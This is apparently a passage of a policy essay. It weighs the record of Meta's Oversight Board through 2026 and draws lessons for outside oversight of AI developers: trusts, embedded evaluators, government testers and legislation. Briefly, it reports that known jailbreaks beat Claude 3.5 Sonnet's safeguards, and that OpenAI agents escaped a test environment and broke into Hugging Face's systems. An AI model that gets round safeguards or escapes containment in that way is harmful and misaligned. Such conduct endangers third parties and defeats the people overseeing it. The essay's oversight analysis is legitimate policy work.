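In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes, which users write to add context to posts. Meta also loosened its hate-speech rules, notably on immigration and gender. It did not consult the Board about any of these changes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. In April the Board again complained largely about procedure, criticising Meta for announcing the changes in haste and asking it to assess their effect on human rights.

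The episode looks like the irrelevance Douek predicted, but the Board's avoidance of hard questions may not have caused it. Trump was about to return to office, and a company in a hurry to change direction has reason to bypass any overseer, however bold.

Meta did consult the Board later, on a much narrower question. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Review Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2025), Meta asked which factors might justify leaving a country out when it expanded the programme abroad and how to weigh them, but not whether expansion was a good idea.

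The Oversight Board's March 2026 advice, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, warned of risks in repressive states, in some elections and during conflicts. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* points out that the Board made no recommendation on whether Meta should expand the programme at all. This resembles the Board's earlier avoidance, except that this time Meta had framed the question in a way that left that issue out.

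The members went somewhat further than Meta had asked. According to Tech Policy Press, they warned that the programme's basic design may be unsuitable for a platform's main tool against misinformation. A more favourable article in Just Security treats the opinion as evidence that the Board can act as a check on platforms. If so, the check came late, because Meta had already decided to drop its American fact-checkers.

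### Clearer answers in 2026

The prediction about referrals has not come true so far. In January 2026 the Board took up Meta's decision to ban an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Its owner had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was its first ruling on a permanent ban, and the members treated it as a trial extension of their powers from posts to accounts. That is the kind of gradual growth Helfer and Land hoped for. However, Meta controls the trial, and users who lose their accounts still cannot appeal to the Board. The case drew more than 750 public comments, many from banned users, which suggests that many people want that right.

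The members upheld the ban, which was not very difficult because the threats were so severe. The harder question was when Meta should ban people in less obvious cases. Most of the principles the members offered were about process: clear rules, detailed reasons, fair appeals and better reporting. They also addressed the punishment itself, suggesting that a long but temporary suspension might sometimes be fairer than a permanent ban.

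A second account case is now under way. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta banned an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. The account's name contained a racial slur, but its owner had posted nothing apart from the picture. Meta voluntarily referred the case to the Board because it finds it hard to judge from a profile alone how someone means to use an account.

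The best evidence against the charge that the Board avoided hard questions is a September 2026 ruling that began with a user's appeal. Someone had posted a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". Meta decided that the video broke no rules and did not need an AI label. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a majority of the Board told Meta to remove the video as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes.

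A minority thought the video was aimed at the politician's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. The members also considered what should have happened if the video had not been hate speech, a question they could have left alone. Most would have kept it up with a prominent warning label, some preferred a milder label, and others would have removed it. They explained where they disagreed in a case about immigration, a subject on which Meta had recently relaxed its rules.

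The Board's October 2026 statement on elections was less effective. Meta blamed technical faults for its mistakes over the No Kings and Lula accounts, as Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*. The Board complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its election work succeeds or fails. It had asked for these more than three years earlier, in a 2023 ruling on Brazil's previous presidential election, and could only ask again.

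### Less money from Meta

Meta has also become less generous. In 2024 it promised the Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 Meta added enough to keep the Board running through 2028. Co-chair Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had also promised to keep referring difficult cases.

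He did not give the amount. TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), citing the newsletter Platformer, puts it at less than half a year's funding at the 2024 rate. By this account, Meta had cut the Board's funding earlier in the year, was planning further cuts, and might still stop paying after 2028.

The cuts suggest that Meta values the Board less than it did, but they do not show that avoiding hard questions was the cause. Douek's theory makes this hard to test because it predicts trouble for the Board whether it is too timid or too tough. The theory also suggests that members will become more careful as Meta's support weakens. The deepfake ruling is evidence against this, although a single ruling about a local politician did Meta very little harm.

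### Competition from Europe

Douek thought the Board might do better if it had rivals, and she hoped the EU's Digital Services Act would provide some. Under the Act, users in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified by a national regulator. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube.

These bodies compete with the Board mainly for complaints. A user whose post was removed can go to one of them instead of hoping the Board selects their case, which it rarely does. The law makes platforms bear most of the cost, so the bodies rely less on one company's goodwill. But platforms do not have to accept their decisions, and the Act does not require the bodies to publish reasoned rulings. They must report figures on their disputes to the regulator, but these mostly show how busy the bodies are and reveal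 little about how they reach decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe is an unusual rival because the Oversight Board's trust paid to set it up. The Act gives users another place to complain but does little to create a competitor whose reasoning readers could compare with the Board's.

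## What follows for outside oversight of AI companies

Douek wrote her 2024 article for people designing oversight of content moderation. It does not assess AI companies, so any lessons for AI developers are inferences. These inferences are reasonable because Douek thinks the habit of rewarding procedure over results affects regulation "far beyond the Board itself", and because Board members now offer the Board as a model for AI.

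Her criticisms suggest five questions to ask about any outside overseer:

1. What result should it produce, and how will anyone measure that? The Board counted the recommendations Meta adopted, which revealed little about whether users were better off.
2. Who sets its remit? Meta kept ranking and advertising away from the Board.
3. Can it compel information? The Board could not, and Meta misled it about cross-check.
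4. Must it answer hard cases? The Board handed back the question of whether Donald Trump could return.
5. Who checks its work? The Board chose the figures by which it advertised its own success.

### An Oversight Board for AI

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose that AI developers accept independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Each body's members would come from around the world, serve fixed terms and lose their seats only for cause. The developer would have to obey some rulings and reply publicly to the rest. Members would judge it against standards it could not change for convenience, such as a published charter or international human rights law.

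The plan would protect members from reprisals, but it leaves most of the five questions open. Yoshino and Lemos do not specify which harms the body should reduce. As evidence for the model, they cite the Board's more than 200 decisions and Meta's adoption, in whole or in part, of roughly 75% of its recommendations. Douek distrusts this kind of figure. They want a "defined remit" but do not explain who would define it. Their minimum requirements include a "duty to act", which might or might not oblige members to settle hard questions, but do not include a right to see documents or unreleased models. They also ask for irrevocable funding, but the Board had an irrevocable grant and still came to depend on Meta for more money.

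Human rights law could help such a body decide whether a chatbot may refuse to discuss politics, but it offers much less guidance on how much risk of cyberattacks a company may accept when it releases a model.

Other Board statements are less specific. In *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urge every platform to accept "some form of independent oversight". Douek complained about this sort of general appeal because people can support it without agreeing on what the overseer is for. In the title of its 2026 open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*, the Board at least concedes that the design matters.

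The Board has also started to examine AI models itself. In July 2026 it published a study of whether 10 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, restrict their users' free expression. Outsiders can test a public chatbot without the developer's help, but they learn little about unreleased models or about why a company released a particular model. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board. According to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, Meta had so far declined to go ahead with the Board's plan to work with other companies. Meta therefore still has a say in the Board's remit, even though the Board hopes to oversee Meta's competitors.

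Board member Suzanne Nossel makes a narrower case in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, her review of the "constitution" in which the AI developer Anthropic sets out the values it wants its model Claude to follow. She objects that users get no appeal or independent review, and asks for explanations and a way to contest harmful answers or unexplained refusals. She admits that the Board's own powers are "sharply limited".

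A rival proposal, excerpted by The Living Library, would have AI developers build internal courts whose rulings gradually clarify the ambiguous rules their models follow. Its supporters think this would suit AI far better than a copy of the Oversight Board. Such a court would at least have to give answers, since a model needs definite guidance on how to behave. But the court would belong to the company, so it could do little to restrain the company's leaders.

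### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic has given outsiders power over its board of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who select and remove a growing share of the directors. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority. The Trust can also block company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

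On paper this is much more power than the Oversight Board has. Directors can normally see a company's internal records and replace its chief executive, while the Board can order Meta to restore a post.

The Trust can lose its majority when a seat is vacant. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the Trust's directors could not outvote the others until the seat was filled. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties.

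Anthropic's founders will also keep a great deal of control after the company goes public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for the share sale on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, which would run the company only once enough founders had left. New shareholders will add pressure for profit, which *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) describes as a test of the company's founding commitment.

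Critics see some merit in the Trust. Yoshino and Lemos call it "genuinely innovative" but complain of "near-total opacity" because its governing agreement is not public. They also object that trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders can override them through powers that are poorly understood. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The Trust's main public acts have been appointments. Anthropic says the Trust exists to keep a responsible balance between financial success and the company's mission, but its success at this would be hard to measure. If the trustees or their directors have argued over a dangerous release, outsiders have no way to find out. The Oversight Board has nearly the opposite problem, because it must publish its reasons but has little power over the company. Trustees do not need public approval to use their powers,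 so they have less motive than the Board to avoid controversy. But without published reasons, the public can't check whether they have the courage to act.

### Outside testers and auditors

Testers investigate what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Auditors check whether a company's safety practices match its promises or an agreed standard. By September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and other company leaders had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

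More than 100 experts signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk staff, to speak privately with employees and to report directly to the company's board. A company could not own its evaluators or make their pay depend on what they find. It could remove sensitive material from their reports, but only within a time limit and for reasons such as security or privacy. The evaluators would need protection from lawsuits and funding cuts after an unflattering report.

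These terms would give evaluators much better information than Meta gave the Board, but no power to stop a release, and companies can still refuse the terms. David Duvenaud, who used to lead an evaluation team at Anthropic, signed the letter and said that companies should not be "grading their own homework". He added that OpenAI had not disclosed all its loss-of-control incidents (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in telling the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). The groups want Congress to make independent audits compulsory.

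Some reformers want governments to license private organisations to verify that AI developers meet public safety goals. In some versions, a developer that passes gets protection from certain lawsuits. Licensing would give the verifiers a standing that no single company could take away. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, lenient ones may win more business, so officials would have to oversee the verifiers.

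The UK AI Security Institute avoids that problem because the British government pays for it. It began without legal power to demand access to models and has relied on companies to cooperate. In one of its early published tests, in November 2024, the Institute and its American counterpart found that known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, often worked on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That finding is closer to a measure of risk than a count of adopted recommendations is. But the report appeared four weeks after Anthropic had released the model, and the testers did not have to decide whether the model was safe enough to release. It is reasonable to leave that decision out of a tester's job if somebody else is required to make it.

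The Institute needs checking too, because an overseer that works with dangerous systems can add to the risk it is meant to reduce. LawAI (2026) lists it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

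### An invented example

Suppose an overseer reviews a company's model releases and makes 60 recommendations, of which the company adopts 48, or 80%. If someone has verified the changes, we know that the company usually does what the overseer asks. But the changes may not have mattered, or the company may have made them anyway. For example, 45 of the 48 adopted recommendations might have asked for clearer documents, while the 12 the company refused included every request to delay a release.

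Suppose one adopted recommendation was to strengthen the safeguards against using a model for cyberattacks. Testers make the same 200 attempts to get around the safeguards before and after the change, and the number that succeed falls from 30 (15%) to 6 (3%). This is good evidence that the new safeguards work against those methods. Testers should also try methods the company has not seen, because real attackers will.

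The number of successful attacks could still rise. Suppose the model becomes more popular and criminals go from 1,000 attempts a month to 10,000, succeeding as often as the testers did:

| Situation | Attempts a month | Success rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| After the change | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| Same growth, no change | 10,000 | 15% | 1,500 |

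Misuse has doubled, but the recommendation prevents about 1,200 successful attempts a month. To show that risk fell, the overseer would need test results and estimates of both real misuse and the damage each successful attempt does. To show that its own work helped, it would need a comparison, such as similar models that nobody reviewed.

Rare disasters are harder to assess. If each release had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 54% chance that none of the 12 did (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). A clean record over 12 releases is therefore weak evidence that the releases were safe.

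### Where the comparison with Meta breaks down

Yoshino and Lemos accept that AI raises different technical questions, but they think the problem of restraining private power is "fundamentally the same". Their argument is convincing for overseers' funding and tenure, since overseers who fear for their budget have reason to be cautious in any industry. It is less convincing for the Board's method of choosing a few cases and explaining them in public.

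Meta makes millions of moderation decisions a day, often about posts that people can judge for themselves. AI developers make few major release decisions, and these depend on technical tests that the developers may have good reason to keep secret. For example, a full account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help attackers. But withholding such details makes it harder for the public to apply the kind of pressure the Board relies on.

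AI companies' mistakes are also harder to undo than Meta's. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, although the delay may matter, but a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot get every copy back. Nossel expects that once Claude is in wide use, adding missing constraints will be "virtually impossible".

This weakens Douek's 2019 case for letting a company overrule its overseer as long as it explains why. If a company ignores a warning and releases a dangerous model, its explanation may come too late to help. For the most serious risks, an overseer would need to act before release and have the power to delay it. It would also need a deadline for its decisions. Otherwise, by putting off a decision, it could block a safe model indefinitely or, if releases went ahead by default, allow a dangerous one to be released.

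The comparison works better for the everyday behaviour of chatbots. Refusals are common, users can see them, and the company can correct most of them later. An appeals body of the kind Nossel wants could be useful here, though, like the Board, it would hear only a tiny fraction of complaints.

### What a law could fix

A law could give an overseer steady funding, a remit that the company cannot shrink and a right to information. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

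A law can also bind competitors, which an overseer of a single company cannot do. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a promise to accept embedded evaluators but not to slow development of the most advanced models unless the whole industry does.

Officials would still depend on a company's staff to explain its systems, and they would need enough expertise to notice a misleading answer. They would also depend on politicians for their budget and powers. In August 2026 a Lawfare podcast discussed a regulator that the White House might model on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. One guest, the former National Security Agency official Vinh Nguyen, wanted "more voices outside of the frontier labs and the governments".

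Legal force would not define the overseer's goals, either. Douek warns that political incentives favour oversight that is "formalistic and unmoored from substantive goals". *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly warns that AI risk management, on its current path, will multiply technical practices that suit large companies and their experts but do too little to reduce harm. The organisations that wrote to the Senate ask for binding standards and compulsory audits, but not for any measure of whether these work.

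A legislature would do better to name the harms it wants to reduce, and make the overseer publish evidence about them, than to require risk assessments and audits from every developer and treat their completion as success. The evidence could include repeated tests of the same safeguards and a record of serious incidents. The overseer could also list every release that went ahead despite its warnings. A separate body, such as a national audit office, could check the figures.
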